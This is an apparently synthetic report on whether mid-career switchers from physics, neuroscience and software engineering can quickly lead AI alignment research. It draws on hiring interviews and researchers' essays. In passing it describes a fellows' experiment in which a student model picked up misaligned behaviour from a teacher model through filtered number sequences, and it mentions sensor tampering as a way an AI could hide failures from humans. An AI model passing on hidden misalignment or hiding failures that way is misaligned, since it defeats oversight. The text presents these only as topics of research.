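# Mid-career switchers from physics, neuroscience and software engineering as leaders of AI alignment research

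## Who senior switchers are and what leading alignment research involves

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable. Some researchers join the field mid-career, after years in physics, neuroscience or software engineering. People considering this switch, and organisations that might hire them, want to know whether someone with ten years in another field can lead alignment research sooner than a newcomer without that experience. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, self-reports and single careers, so a confident answer either way deserves some suspicion.

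In this report, a "senior switcher" is someone who moves into alignment after about five or more years (a working threshold) of professional or postdoctoral work in another field. Kyungeun Lim, who appears in ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*, is a clear example. ERA runs a fellowship, which in this field means a funded, fixed-term programme that pairs entrants with established researchers. Lim earned a PhD in physics at Columbia, did postdoctoral research at Yale and co-authored more than 25 publications with dark matter and neutrino collaborations. She then worked in machine learning and data science at a large company and at a startup. She now researches machine unlearning (making a trained model lose particular knowledge) and interpretability (trying to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations).

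Lim's career also shows how much switchers differ in preparation. All of them have to learn some of the deep learning skills and literature that alignment research requires. Lim probably learned part of this in industry, before she started working on alignment, while a neuroscientist who comes straight from the lab may still have nearly all of it to learn.

### What an alignment project consists of

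Some alignment research is theoretical, but much of the current work is empirical and usually studies language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who has supervised more than twenty papers, divides a project into four stages. The researcher first chooses a problem, either after a long search or by taking one from a mentor. Next, the researcher explores it by running many quick experiments without a firm hypothesis, on a question as loose as what changes inside a language model when its developers train it to chat. Once the researcher has a claim precise enough to be proved false, they test it by running experiments that distinguish it from rival explanations, comparing their results with those of simple methods, and looking for bugs. Finally, the researcher writes up the findings,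 compressing them into a few claims and making a case that would persuade a sceptic. While writing, the researcher often finds that an experiment is missing and goes back a stage or two.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example from its fellows programme. The fellows had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. The student came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way, even when the fellows rigorously filtered the data. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model. This suggests that the numbers carried no hidden message about owls, since a student built on a different base would probably have picked it up as well.

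A competent programmer could probably have run most of the training jobs in that project. It took a different skill to think of asking whether bare numbers could transmit a preference, and then whether the effect would survive a change of base model. That skill is most of what people mean by leading research.

### Leads, managers and research taste

A research lead chooses research questions, directs others' work on them and is responsible for the results. The questions usually belong to a research agenda, a connected set of questions and methods that a person or team pursues over several projects. An agenda can involve many people. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of who is working on what, lists nearly thirty researchers in its entry for Google's safety work. A lead who picks the wrong agenda can waste years of other people's time as well as their own.

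Rohin Shah, also at Google DeepMind, distinguishes research leads from research helpers in a set of career answers, Shah (2021), *FAQ*. Leads generate the research agendas, while helpers carry out the projects that leads propose and need less research experience. People typically become leads through a PhD in AI or something similar, though Shah also identifies several leads without a PhD. It is unclear how far a doctorate in particle physics counts as "something similar", because it shows that its holder can do research, but not necessarily research on language models.

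Research managers, by contrast, support researchers' planning, progress and development without necessarily setting the research questions. The role is common at MATS, a nonprofit whose fellowship pairs new researchers in AI safety (the wider field that includes alignment) with established ones for about three months. According to *what i like about mats and research management*, a MATS mentor and fellow by default meet for thirty minutes a week and talk only about the research, while the manager works with the fellow on everything else.

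In practice, the division isn't strict. The job description in MATS's *Research Manager* says that managers talk with fellows and mentors about the direction of projects and sometimes comment on papers. One manager's list of duties, in *about my job research manager*, includes "pseudo-mentorship", meaning feedback on which experiments to run and whether a direction is tractable. So a switcher who gets the job because of ten years' experience managing people will sometimes need an opinion about the science.

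That opinion draws on research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, scope them well and drop failing ones without constant guidance. Nanda uses the term more broadly, to include noticing which odd results deserve a second look, designing experiments that distinguish two hypotheses, and finding the most interesting account of the findings that the evidence supports. The broader sense is useful here because a switcher might be good at one of these skills and poor at another. For example, an experimental physicist could design a clean test on the first day but not know which questions about language models are worth testing.

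### Five parts of seniority

Seniority also comes in different kinds. A physicist with ten years of solo theoretical papers and an engineer who has run a team of twelve are both senior, but they have little in common. Asking whether "seniority" carries over to alignment research combines at least five things that might carry over to different degrees.

Technical skill is the ability to personally write training code, run experiments and find out why results look wrong. Senior people usually have plenty of it, though often in tools that alignment researchers do not use.

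Research judgement consists of taste, in Nanda's wide sense, and the habits of doubt that keep a researcher from believing an appealing result too early. Transfer, the use of knowledge or skill from one field to perform well in another, is hardest to establish for this part of the work because a bad choice of question may take months to become apparent.

Management means planning other people's work, giving them feedback, hiring, and noticing when someone is stuck. Some switchers have done this for years, while others have published many papers but never supervised anyone.

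Reputation and contacts determine who answers a switcher's emails and who will vouch for them. The study of scientific careers offers precedent for counting reputation and contacts as part of ability. *Editor's Introduction*, an essay on scientific and technical human capital, divides a scientist's capacity to contribute knowledge into social networks and human capital, which includes education, scientific knowledge, craft knowledge and technical skill. A physicist who changes fields brings their human capital, perhaps diminished, but leaves most of their network behind.

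Finally, leading alignment research requires knowledge of the field's own problems: which failures of AI systems researchers worry about, which remedies they have tried, and why those remedies disappointed. Age doesn't help here, and a 24-year-old who has spent two years solely on alignment may well know more about these problems than a full professor of neuroscience.

### Too few people to supervise

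The question matters beyond the switchers themselves because, by most accounts, alignment has too few research leads. In the fourth quarter of 2025, John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS with hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field, and they included AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most of the interviews covered technical work, and fewer covered governance.

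Teichman's main finding is that organisations have too few senior people who can supervise juniors, even where funding exists. Each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of people well, and growing too fast overloads them. Organisations therefore hire very selectively, looking for people who need little supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set an agenda and contribute straight away. Some larger organisations did have spare capacity, but internal limits on headcount kept them from using it.

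Organisations want senior people, but the evidence they trust most is direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they already know. In Teichman's interviews, such evidence counted for more than credentials, job interviews or even publications. A switcher's referees are mostly in the old field. The finding therefore suggests that, although demand for senior people is strong, individual switchers will have real difficulty proving that they are the people organisations want.

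Teichman describes the study as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, so it contains no figure for how many of the 23 interviewees named supervision as their main constraint. MATS also has a stake in the findings, because it runs a fellowship and the study concludes that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of published material on hiring in the field and also found a shortage of senior researchers who could mentor juniors, with research managers especially hard to find. This confirmation is only partly independent because, as Zurek warns, the review relies heavily on a few prolific sources, especially MATS outside the section on grantmaking. It also cites research by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, that pointed the same way. The shortage is probably real, but its size is unknown.

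Meanwhile, the number of juniors keeps rising. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, Topaz et al. (2026) estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people would go through research fellowships in 2026. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted the equivalent of 604 full-time staff in technical AI safety in 2025. By these figures, there would be more than three fellows in 2026 for every full-time-equivalent technical worker the year before.

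The comparison exaggerates somewhat. Topaz's estimate is a projection, based partly on data that ended in late 2024, and it covers about twenty programmes, some in governance. It also combines programmes with very different commitments. MATS (2026) offered its autumn fellows ten funded weeks, with a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing. SPAR is remote, pays no stipend and accepts part-timers. It took about 300 people in a single batch, roughly three times the MATS intake, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. The estimate may count someone twice if they do both programmes in one year.

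Even after a generous discount, far more people want direction than can give it. Fellowships can grow quickly because half an hour of a mentor's time each week is enough to support a fellow, but an employer who hires one takes on years of supervision. Experienced physicists and engineers would ease this shortage of supervisors, the field's tightest constraint, if they could supervise others after modest retraining, but they would worsen it if they needed as much supervision as everyone else.

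### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

People can lead alignment research in more than one way, and much of the field now describes the differences in terms that come from MATS. The terms date from an earlier round of 31 anonymous interviews in the winter and spring of 2024. In their write-up for MATS, yams, Jones and colleagues sorted researchers into three types.

An Iterator runs experiments quickly and learns from each one what to try next; Nanda is one of their examples. A Connector thinks up new research agendas, joining theory to experiment at the edge of what the field understands, as the alignment theorist Paul Christiano has done. An Amplifier can do useful research but contributes most by making other researchers more productive, through communication and managing people and projects. Research managers are mostly Amplifiers. A research lead may be a Connector, or an Iterator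 whose research taste has matured over many experiments.

The types are rough, and yams and colleagues concede that they fit experienced people worst, because abilities tend to converge over a career. This makes them less useful for describing senior switchers, but they still reflect real differences in what employers want. In the 2025 interviews for MATS, technical organisations mostly wanted Iterators, though a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI systems take over routine experimental work. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing.

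Some people think that years of choosing problems and running teams teach judgement that works in any technical field, so senior switchers need only learn the tools before leading. Others think switchers start again as juniors, because good judgement about alignment comes only from doing alignment research. A third view is that readiness depends on the leadership role. The same person might be ready to manage alignment researchers within months and still be years away from setting a research agenda for them.

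## The case that seniority carries over

Few people who expect senior switchers to lead soon after they arrive have set out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from what several of them have written, it has four premises:

1. Alignment has few settled methods, so people already in the field have only a small head start.
2. The field is short of people who can do hard technical work when nobody knows the way to an answer.
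3. That ability takes years to build, and many senior scientists and engineers already have it.
4. Deep learning takes far less time to learn.

If all four are true, teaching an accomplished physicist deep learning is quicker than developing the physicist's abilities in a graduate who knows deep learning. An organisation short of research leads should recruit from physics departments and software companies, and expect the recruits to lead before long.

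### A field without settled methods

Researchers often call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has no agreed set of problems, methods and standards of success. A newcomer to alignment has less to learn than a newcomer to a mature science, where these have built up over decades, and some of what they learn may turn out to be wrong.

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, goes further in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He had hoped that the field would settle on good methods and speed up, but by the end of 2024 he thought it was settling on bad ones. He thinks most researchers work on easy problems instead of ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He calls this "streetlighting", after the drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under the streetlight because the light is there. If he is right, newcomers have missed little, because insiders have spent their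 years mostly on the wrong problems. He would like physicists who move into alignment to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they don't pick up its habits.

Wentworth takes it as given that most research is streetlighting and refers doubters to earlier essays, but readers still disagree about it. LessWrong, a forum where the post appeared, reviews older posts each year. In the 2024 round, one reviewer marked the post down, arguing that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation of tractable problems. Another marked it up and found the description of streetlighting insightful, but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity and taste.

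In 2026 the premise is probably true of alignment's goals and false of much of its daily practice. Researchers still disagree about what the central problems are. A commenter on Wentworth's post noted that the lists of core problems Wentworth links to all differ, and that Paul Christiano once wrote a 27-point list of disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent theorist. Experimental work on language models, by contrast, has the recognisable routine that Nanda describes, so a newcomer to it starts well behind people who already do it. The demand for Iterators also suggests that many organisations have established lines of work to iterate on.

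Even where methods are unsettled, insiders may have a larger head start than the premise allows. Much of what they know is which approaches have failed. Failures often go unpublished, so a physicist entering the field can't learn about many of them by reading and has to know whom to ask. One of Wentworth's readers compared alignment to cognitive neuroscience, where researchers took a while to discover how much effort they were wasting on studies that others had already tried and never reported. The reader suspected that alignment has a similar problem, even without journals that reject null results.

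A defender of the view could answer that knowing about past failures also discourages people too soon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pioneered theoretical work on alignment and later more or less declared defeat. Another commenter thought many people had concluded from this that every approach like MIRI's was doomed. An outsider who never drew that conclusion might try again with better tools. But the commenter also said that MIRI, out of hubris, had engaged too little with earlier research. A physicist who deliberately ignores the existing field could easily make the same mistake.

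### Which ability is scarce

Wentworth explains the shortage with stories about imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI system to report what it knows even when humans can't check. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a human can judge between them. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he stays and keeps his funding. Over time, the field fills up with people who chose easy problems. A third newcomer, Carol, notices a deep difficulty in Alice's problem, that tampering with the sensors can hide a failure from the humans who rely on them. She can't see where to begin, and within seconds she turns back to something easier.

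He thinks physicists tend to see ways to make progress as soon as they understand the hard parts. His main example is the people who attend ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He says the work takes roughly "physics postdoc" ability, and believes that a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, gives people less general technical skill. The qualification itself doesn't matter to him, and he has only an undergraduate degree.

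Wentworth later clarified that he thinks physicists stand out mainly for how much applied mathematics they know, rather than for raw intelligence. People usually start making progress on an alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something they have met before, then borrowing the tools that work there. Someone with more tools is more likely to have one that fits.

Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, argued in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) that the field was short of engineers. OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before, and he thought researchers might find early versions of the failures they feared from later systems by studying it. Experiments on a model like that required custom software of hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had experience building software on that scale. He urged engineers to apply if they could add a feature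 to a major machine learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. Applicants had to be great software engineers and easy to get on with. Everything else, including being comfortable with machine learning papers, was a bonus.

A year later, Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) extended the invitation to web developers, product managers, designers and founders. This claim is much broader, since a good designer and a good distributed-systems engineer share few skills.

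PIBBSS, a programme now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits outsiders for different reasons. In *PIBBSS*, Ammann (2022) describes its aim as bringing knowledge to alignment from fields that study intelligent behaviour in natural systems. Its summer fellowship mostly takes people who have doctorates or are close to finishing them. In *Retrospective*, Nora Ammann and Dusan Nesic say they believe many fields beyond computer science have useful, perhaps critical, insights and methods to contribute, and that they knew of no other programme designed to bring people from those fields into technical safety research. They also want alignment research to draw on more ways of thinking, which makes sense if nobody knows which approach will work.

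On this account, switchers mainly bring knowledge of a subject. PIBBSS looks to the natural and social sciences for foundational contributions to AI safety, so a neuroscientist is valuable partly because she knows about brains. Her advantage probably shrinks on projects unrelated to brains, whereas the physicist Wentworth has in mind should be useful on almost any hard theoretical problem.

The sharpest disagreement is between Wentworth and Jones. Jones wanted people to build and run large experiments, because he thought it plausible that solving a problem in GPT-3 would help solve the equivalent problem in a later system. Wentworth wants people to work on the problems that current experiments avoid, and he counts the hope that solving easier problems will help as one of the excuses researchers make for avoiding the hard ones. If failures in today's models resemble those of far more capable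 ones, an excellent engineer may be worth more to the field than an excellent theorist. Otherwise, the engineer will help people work more efficiently on problems that are easy to study but don't help with the later failures.

Some of Wentworth's readers held views close to Jones's. One called theoretical alignment research "a castle in the clouds" and thought the community's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models. Someone else replied that people who dismiss the theory soon fall back on its analogies when they have to predict what a superintelligent system would do.

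Everyone cited here sees the shortage in their own area. Wentworth works on the kind of theory he wants physicists to join, Jones was recruiting for Anthropic, and PIBBSS runs a fellowship for the scientists it thinks the field is missing. The critical reviewer made this complaint about Wentworth, describing most of the post as a person who likes physics-style approaches objecting to other people's taste. Their shared enthusiasm for outsiders counts for less than it would from people with nothing to gain, though they may all be right about their own areas.

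### From solving problems to choosing them

The best argument for recruiting experienced people is that nobody seems able to train them quickly. Wentworth made some attempt to train people in the skills he wants and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. Jones and several other engineers tried seriously to define great software engineering and failed, because much of it is tacit. If the people who have a skill can't describe it, a short course is unlikely to teach it, so it makes sense to look for people who have already learned it through long experience.

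This supports a certain kind of seniority more than seniority in general. Many physics postdocs are only a few years past their doctorate, and Wentworth gives no reason to prefer a professor with thirty years' experience. He also thinks self-study could in principle teach people most of what they need to know, if they stay motivated. If physicists should keep mostly to themselves, a professor's experience of running a department or winning over colleagues is hardly relevant.

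There is less evidence that the people he wants would succeed. ILIAD is a poor test, because physicists who had looked at alignment and found no way to contribute had little reason to attend. One reader asked whether anyone had checked what happens when physics postdocs work on the core problems, and whether ILIAD had produced anything after six months. Another thought the field had more or less tried this already, citing Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who worked on safety at OpenAI and, in this reader's opinion, stuck to techniques he already knew. Aaronson is only one case, as the reader conceded, and he isn't a physicist, but ILIAD is also only one conference.

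Figures from MATS also cast doubt on Wentworth's account of who is already in the field. He blames streetlighting largely on recruitment through student clubs associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. A commenter citing the figures replied that only about 20% of MATS fellows over roughly four programmes had been undergraduates, and that about half the people it accepted were working professionals. If the field is still mostly streetlighting, work experience alone doesn't prevent it. Wentworth could fairly reply that most of those professionals lack the technical breadth of a physics postdoc.

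A more basic difficulty is that solving hard problems and choosing them are different skills. Theoretical physicists inherit many open questions that their colleagues already think worth answering, and they often discover their mistakes when a proof fails or a measurement contradicts them. Someone working on the alignment of systems that don't exist yet gets much less help of either kind. A strong record in physics therefore shows that a person can solve problems, but it may be little evidence that they would choose the right ones in a field where researchers haven't agreed on the questions.

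A doctoral student in field theory who replied to Wentworth had started several physics projects without the necessary background and then worked them out, which is the ability that proponents of this argument value. Yet the student had no concrete ideas for AI research topics and expected to have them only after working on the problem with somebody for a while. This describes someone who wants a supervisor, although it is a single self-report and the ideas might well have come quickly.

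Long experience in a neighbouring area doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Another commenter recalled that many academics, plenty of whom had spent their careers on AI, disliked GPT-2, an early language model. The commenter also recalled that almost nobody noticed an influential paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as they grow. This anecdote is weaker evidence than studies of scientists who change field, but it does count against assuming that good research taste carries over to a new field.

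Wentworth thinks researchers should choose problems by asking whether their work is general enough to stay relevant once people have solved the rest of the problem and changed several other things to do so. He thinks most research on current models fails this test. He is more positive about interpretability, which he said might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. The test is sensible, but a switcher has to know what the rest of the problem looks like to apply it, and a physics career doesn't teach that.

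He could also say that switchers don't have to choose alone. If physicists can see how to approach a problem once they understand its hard parts, someone who knows alignment can point those parts out. That is a good reason to recruit physicists, but they would start as excellent collaborators and become leads only later.

Jones and PIBBSS claim less about leadership than Wentworth does. Jones says that Anthropic had no hard distinction between researchers and engineers in 2021, and that some of its purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves (plots of how a model improves during training). Those engineers were doing research but not necessarily directing it. PIBBSS gave most of its 2023 fellows a mentor. A handful pursued their own projects without one, but Ammann and Nesic set a fairly high bar for this and wanted evidence that the fellow could work independently.

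### Deep learning as the easy part

An engineer who knew almost no machine learning asked Jones how far he was from being useful. Jones guessed that someone who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability would need a few months of full-time work. He expected the route to be longer and harder to predict for someone who didn't. Physicists know this mathematics, and many senior engineers learned it at some point.

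Jones was estimating how long it would take before a lack of machine learning skill stopped being the main obstacle to getting a job as a machine learning engineer, which is a much lower bar than leading research. He also thought applicants fell short more in numerical and distributed systems than in machine learning, and someone who has spent ten years building websites may have little experience with either kind of system.

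A lead also needs to know how neural networks usually behave, or they won't recognise a surprising result. Ammann and Nesic quote a fellow who learned from the 2023 programme that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one", and that some might not be useful for interpretability. An introductory course in deep learning probably wouldn't cover this, and a neuroscientist leading a team would want to know it before choosing the team's methods.

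## The case that switchers begin again as junior researchers

People who expect senior switchers to start again as juniors think that researchers learn which questions deserve a year of a team's time mainly from how their own projects turn out, and that these lessons don't transfer well between fields. An introductory course in deep learning is unlikely to teach this judgment either. On this view, a physicist who has watched dozens of projects succeed or fail, none of them in alignment, is hardly better placed than a bright graduate to choose an alignment team's problems, and should at first work on problems that somebody else picks.

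Someone can believe this and still think very highly of switchers, who may write better code than their supervisor, know more mathematics and finish projects sooner. But they lack research taste, which a lead needs more than anyone else on the team.

### Learning taste from results

In posts published in 2025, Neel Nanda wrote that he thought talent matters but that researchers mostly learn taste. He compared this to training a neural network, which gives poor answers at first and improves with more examples and corrections. A new researcher's intuitions also start out poor, and they improve as the researcher makes decisions and later learns which were good.

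Researchers find out within minutes or hours whether their experimental code works. It takes weeks to learn whether they were right to continue or drop a line of research, and it can take months to learn whether the idea was any good. Someone who finished an experiment every working day and a project every four months would get over 200 chances a year to learn about running experiments and three to learn about choosing problems.

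Those three results are also hard to interpret. A programmer can usually find the line that made the code crash, but a researcher whose four-month project fails may not be able to tell whether the question was bad, the experiments were botched, or they were just unlucky. They also never see what would have happened if they had picked a different question.

Feedback on a research direction can come late, as it did with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to recognise as concepts. Many interpretability researchers, including Nanda, worked on improving these tools or applying them to new tasks. He thinks this made some sense while the tools looked as if they might transform the field. By September 2025 he had concluded that they hadn't done so in the way he had hoped, and he discouraged newcomers from making further small refinements.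 A researcher could have run every experiment correctly and still had to wait for the field to find out that the direction was worth less than it seemed.

Nanda also warns that people who catch up by reading often start on work that researchers are already abandoning, because they can't tell from the papers that enthusiasm has faded. A very able switcher could make this mistake and carry out the obsolete project well.

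Alignment researchers have another reason to wait, because even when a project meets its goals, they may not know for years whether it helps with systems much more capable than today's.

### Confidence without the right experience

Nanda thinks research taste often transfers badly from other fields and can bring unhelpful habits with it. His description of taste helps explain why. Part of it is gut feeling about which ideas are promising, and a physicist developed theirs by working on physics. Another part is understanding the subject well enough to say why an experiment would fail. Researchers also need to know the field's open questions and what people have already tried.

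The last ingredient is conviction, which keeps researchers going through setbacks. Switchers probably bring plenty of it, and it may do harm. According to Nanda, people generally become confident in their research ideas well before their intuitions are good enough to justify it. Senior switchers have often earned their confidence by being right for years in another field. Nanda says in *My research process* that too little scepticism feels just like doing research, so they may not notice that they are no longer right.

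Nanda's main remedy is a mentor. Before each meeting, the researcher writes down what they expect the mentor to advise, then compares this with the mentor's actual advice and asks about any differences. In an hour they can get feedback on several decisions that might otherwise take months to test. Mentoring programmes such as MATS have taken a handful of professors as well as undergraduates, and Nanda says that his own MATS fellows can often publish at a top conference within a few months, even if they were completely new to interpretability. They have a mentor who can suggest the problem and tell them when to abandon it.

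Switchers who start as juniors can develop research taste by trying to predict a mentor's advice, which is a better reason to start them there than the idea that everyone should wait their turn. Someone who joins as a lead may have no such mentor and has to learn from the few results that come in each year. A professor who agrees to be a junior for a while might therefore acquire taste sooner than one who insists on leading.

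### The cost of a senior mistake

A junior researcher who picks a bad problem mostly wastes their own time, and a supervisor will often step in early. A lead who assigns five researchers to a hopeless question for eight months wastes more than three years of work. The researchers are unlikely to object if they have even less experience than the lead, and it is hard to contradict someone with a long list of publications. They are also learning to judge which problems are worth working on by imitating the lead, so they may take the lead's bad judgement with them to their next jobs.

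*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) makes nearly the opposite case. Its author wants AI safety organisations to seek out successful mid-career professionals, and thinks that roughly a week of reading and a weekend workshop could teach them about AI safety "to a reasonable degree". The proposal mainly concerns communications, operations and management roles, though the author also wonders about recruiting mathematicians and physicists this way. It is modelled on Praxis, a two-day event whose organisers invited champion debaters based on their competition results. One reader liked the idea but worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to adopt the wrong strategy. The same worry applies to an eminent scientist who argues well for a bad research agenda.

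It is hard to say how often newly arrived senior leads make such errors, because nobody seems to have counted them or compared them with those of leads who have spent years in alignment. Most organisations have some protection, because colleagues criticise proposals and managers are unlikely to give a newcomer full control. The risk is probably greatest when a switcher founds an organisation or brings their own funding, since then nobody else has to approve the agenda.

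### Turning new problems into old ones

Experts in any field tend to treat a new problem as a version of one they already know how to solve. Much of expertise is recognising a familiar structure and applying the method that goes with it. This works well in the expert's own field, where problems that look alike usually are alike. In a new field, problems may be alike only in the features the expert has learned to notice. The expert then solves a similar problem, perhaps very well, but not the original one.

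John Wentworth considers the same habit a strength in physicists, because they have so many mathematical tools to try. But someone with more tools will also see more false resemblances. To tell which resemblances are real, they have to know what features of the alignment problem a solution must account for, and they can't learn that from their old field.

Slow feedback makes this mistake harder to catch. A senior switcher who applies a familiar method soon produces working code and correct mathematics that impress former colleagues, and discovers only afterwards that the question was wrong. A graduate who knows one or two methods gets stuck much sooner and has to ask for help.

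The evidence for this in alignment is mostly anecdotal, like the remark that Scott Aaronson stuck to techniques he already knew. If Wentworth is right about streetlighting, insiders may be no better. A mentor who understands the original problem might expose a false resemblance in an afternoon. That is a good reason to supervise switchers early on, but it hardly shows that they need years of supervision.

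### How long they would remain juniors

Nanda himself doesn't think experienced researchers start from scratch. He tells people who have done research in other fields to expect to relearn at least some of their instincts, but hopes they will learn faster than beginners. He also thinks good judgement is a fairly general skill, and that improving one part of it often improves the others. A neuroscientist who has spent ten years designing control experiments and doubting her own results should be able to use both habits in alignment, even if she chooses her first problem badly. Nanda's advice comes from his own experience in interpretability, and the amount of relearning needed may differ in other areas of alignment.

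The people switchers would learn from may not have had much feedback either. In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Nanda attributed his early success mostly to luck. He had entered interpretability when it was tiny, and he said that people in a fast-growing field can become some of its most experienced researchers extremely quickly. He had been in the field for about four years. In that time, a researcher doing three projects a year would see the results of twelve, plus any they supervised. A switcher could build a similar record in a few years, which is a long time to wait for a leading role but much shorter than another career.

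If researchers can't yet tell which alignment work will matter for more capable systems, part of insiders' research taste may be a sense of what their colleagues admire, and a switcher loses little by lacking that. But insiders have probably also learned which methods give misleading results and which promising ideas tend to fail after a month. They can check both without knowing anything about future systems, and a switcher would be much worse off without this knowledge.

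### Good switchers whom employers can't identify

Experienced people who struggle to get senior posts in alignment might not be ready for them. The main rival explanation is that their senior-level skills carry over, but employers can't recognise them. A physicist might be able to choose excellent problems from the first month but have no way to prove it to employers.

Uladzislau Linnik and Enisa Ismaili were both trying to move into AI safety when they researched *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026), which draws on seven interviews and one written response from staff at AI safety organisations. They asked about hiring "generalists", by which they mean people who work in operations, build organisations or manage research programmes. All but one of the respondents said or implied that personal connections were the most common way in. Linnik and Ismaili suspect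 that hiring managers who have spent most of their careers inside the field have trouble interpreting experience from consulting, government or industry.

The pair then interviewed 25 more people, 18 of them experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven of them organisation leaders or specialists in recruiting and developing staff. They found most of the professionals through the first article, which had called the route into the field unreliable and asked readers what had made their own moves harder than necessary. People with bad experiences therefore had more reason to reply.

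The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience, and some had more than 30. Thirteen people said entering AI safety was the most complicated career change they had made. Five people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to test candidates' values but largely tested familiarity with the community, such as events attended, programmes completed and knowledge of the vocabulary. Three organisations struggled to interpret credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know what employers wanted. One person who matches candidates to jobs had been asked to screen for taste and judgement, among other qualities, with no shared definition of either.

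Hiring could also take months. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who didn't know what they had submitted. Seven of the professionals eventually felt unable to keep trying, and if good candidates give up at this stage, employers don't find out how well they would have done the job.

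One organisation's experience fits the recognition explanation less well. People with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in its work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled. The employer had recognised the candidates' experience and then found that it didn't help them do the work. This is a single case, but it suggests that some of the caution is sensible.

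The 18 professionals came from fields such as technology, policy, law, consulting and operations, and Linnik and Ismaili did not look separately at people who wanted to lead research. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about research leads, whose abilities could be easier or harder for employers to judge. Many people who hire researchers have technical training and may be able to judge a physicist's papers even if they can't judge a finance director's record. But nobody can show that they choose good research problems in a work test lasting a few hours, whereas an operations candidate can demonstrate a good deal in one.

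In Linnik and Ismaili's first round of interviews, one participant thought that even a strong project manager would struggle as a research manager without some research background. Another thought a newcomer could pick up the context in weeks and that seniority mattered more. A reader of their article doubted the estimate of weeks and suspected that the people who gave such figures for generalist roles had low standards.

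John Teichman's interviews for MATS Research are the better guide to hiring researchers. Employers told him that ordinary academic references were of little use because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". They also said that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who did well only under close supervision. Employers are even less likely to be able to tell from a CV and a few interviews.

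This makes it quite likely that employers overlook some switchers who could lead. It also gives employers a reason to be careful, because hiring a bad lead is a serious mistake and they can't reliably spot one in advance. They would act much the same whether most switchers had good taste or hardly any did.

### Separating lack of taste from lack of proof

It would help more to follow the switchers who do get leading roles than to interview more disappointed applicants. Both explanations predict plenty of disappointed applicants, so more interviews with them won't settle the question. If the switchers who get leading roles lacked only proof, they should choose good problems as soon as a respected alignment researcher vouches for them and someone gives them a team. If they lacked taste, their early choices should be poor and should improve with each alignment project they finish, no matter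 who recommended them.

Researchers could also test whether employers are too strict by comparing switchers with insiders in the same jobs. If employers undervalue experience from other fields, the few switchers they appoint have met a higher standard than insiders and should do better on average. If the switchers do worse, employers may have been too lenient. Some of the organisations Teichman interviewed wanted mentors to write standard evaluations of fellows, covering qualities such as taste and independence. Researchers could compare these evaluations with the fellows' performance years later.

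A fellowship could answer this more clearly with an experiment. It could recruit senior switchers and insiders who had already completed several alignment projects, then randomly assign half of each group to work on a mentor's problem and half to choose their own. If the switchers matched the insiders on the mentors' problems but did much worse on problems they chose themselves, they would be missing taste. If they matched the insiders on both, they would already have been ready to choose problems, and employers would have failed to see it.

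Fellowships are small, so it might take several years to collect enough projects. In a faster version, both groups could predict how dozens of finished but unpublished projects had turned out. This would give many more results per person, though it would be a better test of whether people can foresee a clean finding than of whether they know which findings matter.

Someone would also have to judge how good the chosen problems were, and the obvious judges are established alignment researchers. If Wentworth is right that the field prefers easy problems, these judges might give low marks to a physicist who chose a hard and important one.

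## The case that it depends on the leading role

Suppose two alignment teams each offer a job to a neuroscientist who has run a laboratory for ten years. One team wants her to choose the questions five researchers will study for the next year. The other wants her to help five researchers plan their work, get unstuck and finish their papers, on questions somebody else chose. She might be good at helping the researchers within months, but she could easily choose questions badly for years.

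The third view is that most arguments about senior switchers fail to distinguish between jobs like these. "Leading" covers several kinds of work, each of which relies mainly on one or two parts of seniority, and some parts carry over to a new field better than others. If so, people who expect seniority to carry over and people who expect switchers to start again could each be right about different jobs.

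| Job | What it requires | Parts of seniority that help | What a switcher has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a research agenda | Choosing a team's questions over several projects and dropping the bad ones | Research judgement, as far as it transfers | The field's own problems, what people have already tried, how neural networks usually behave |
| Managing researchers | Planning, feedback, coaching, noticing when someone is stuck | Management, plus some experience of research | Where each project fits in the field, and enough technical background to follow it |
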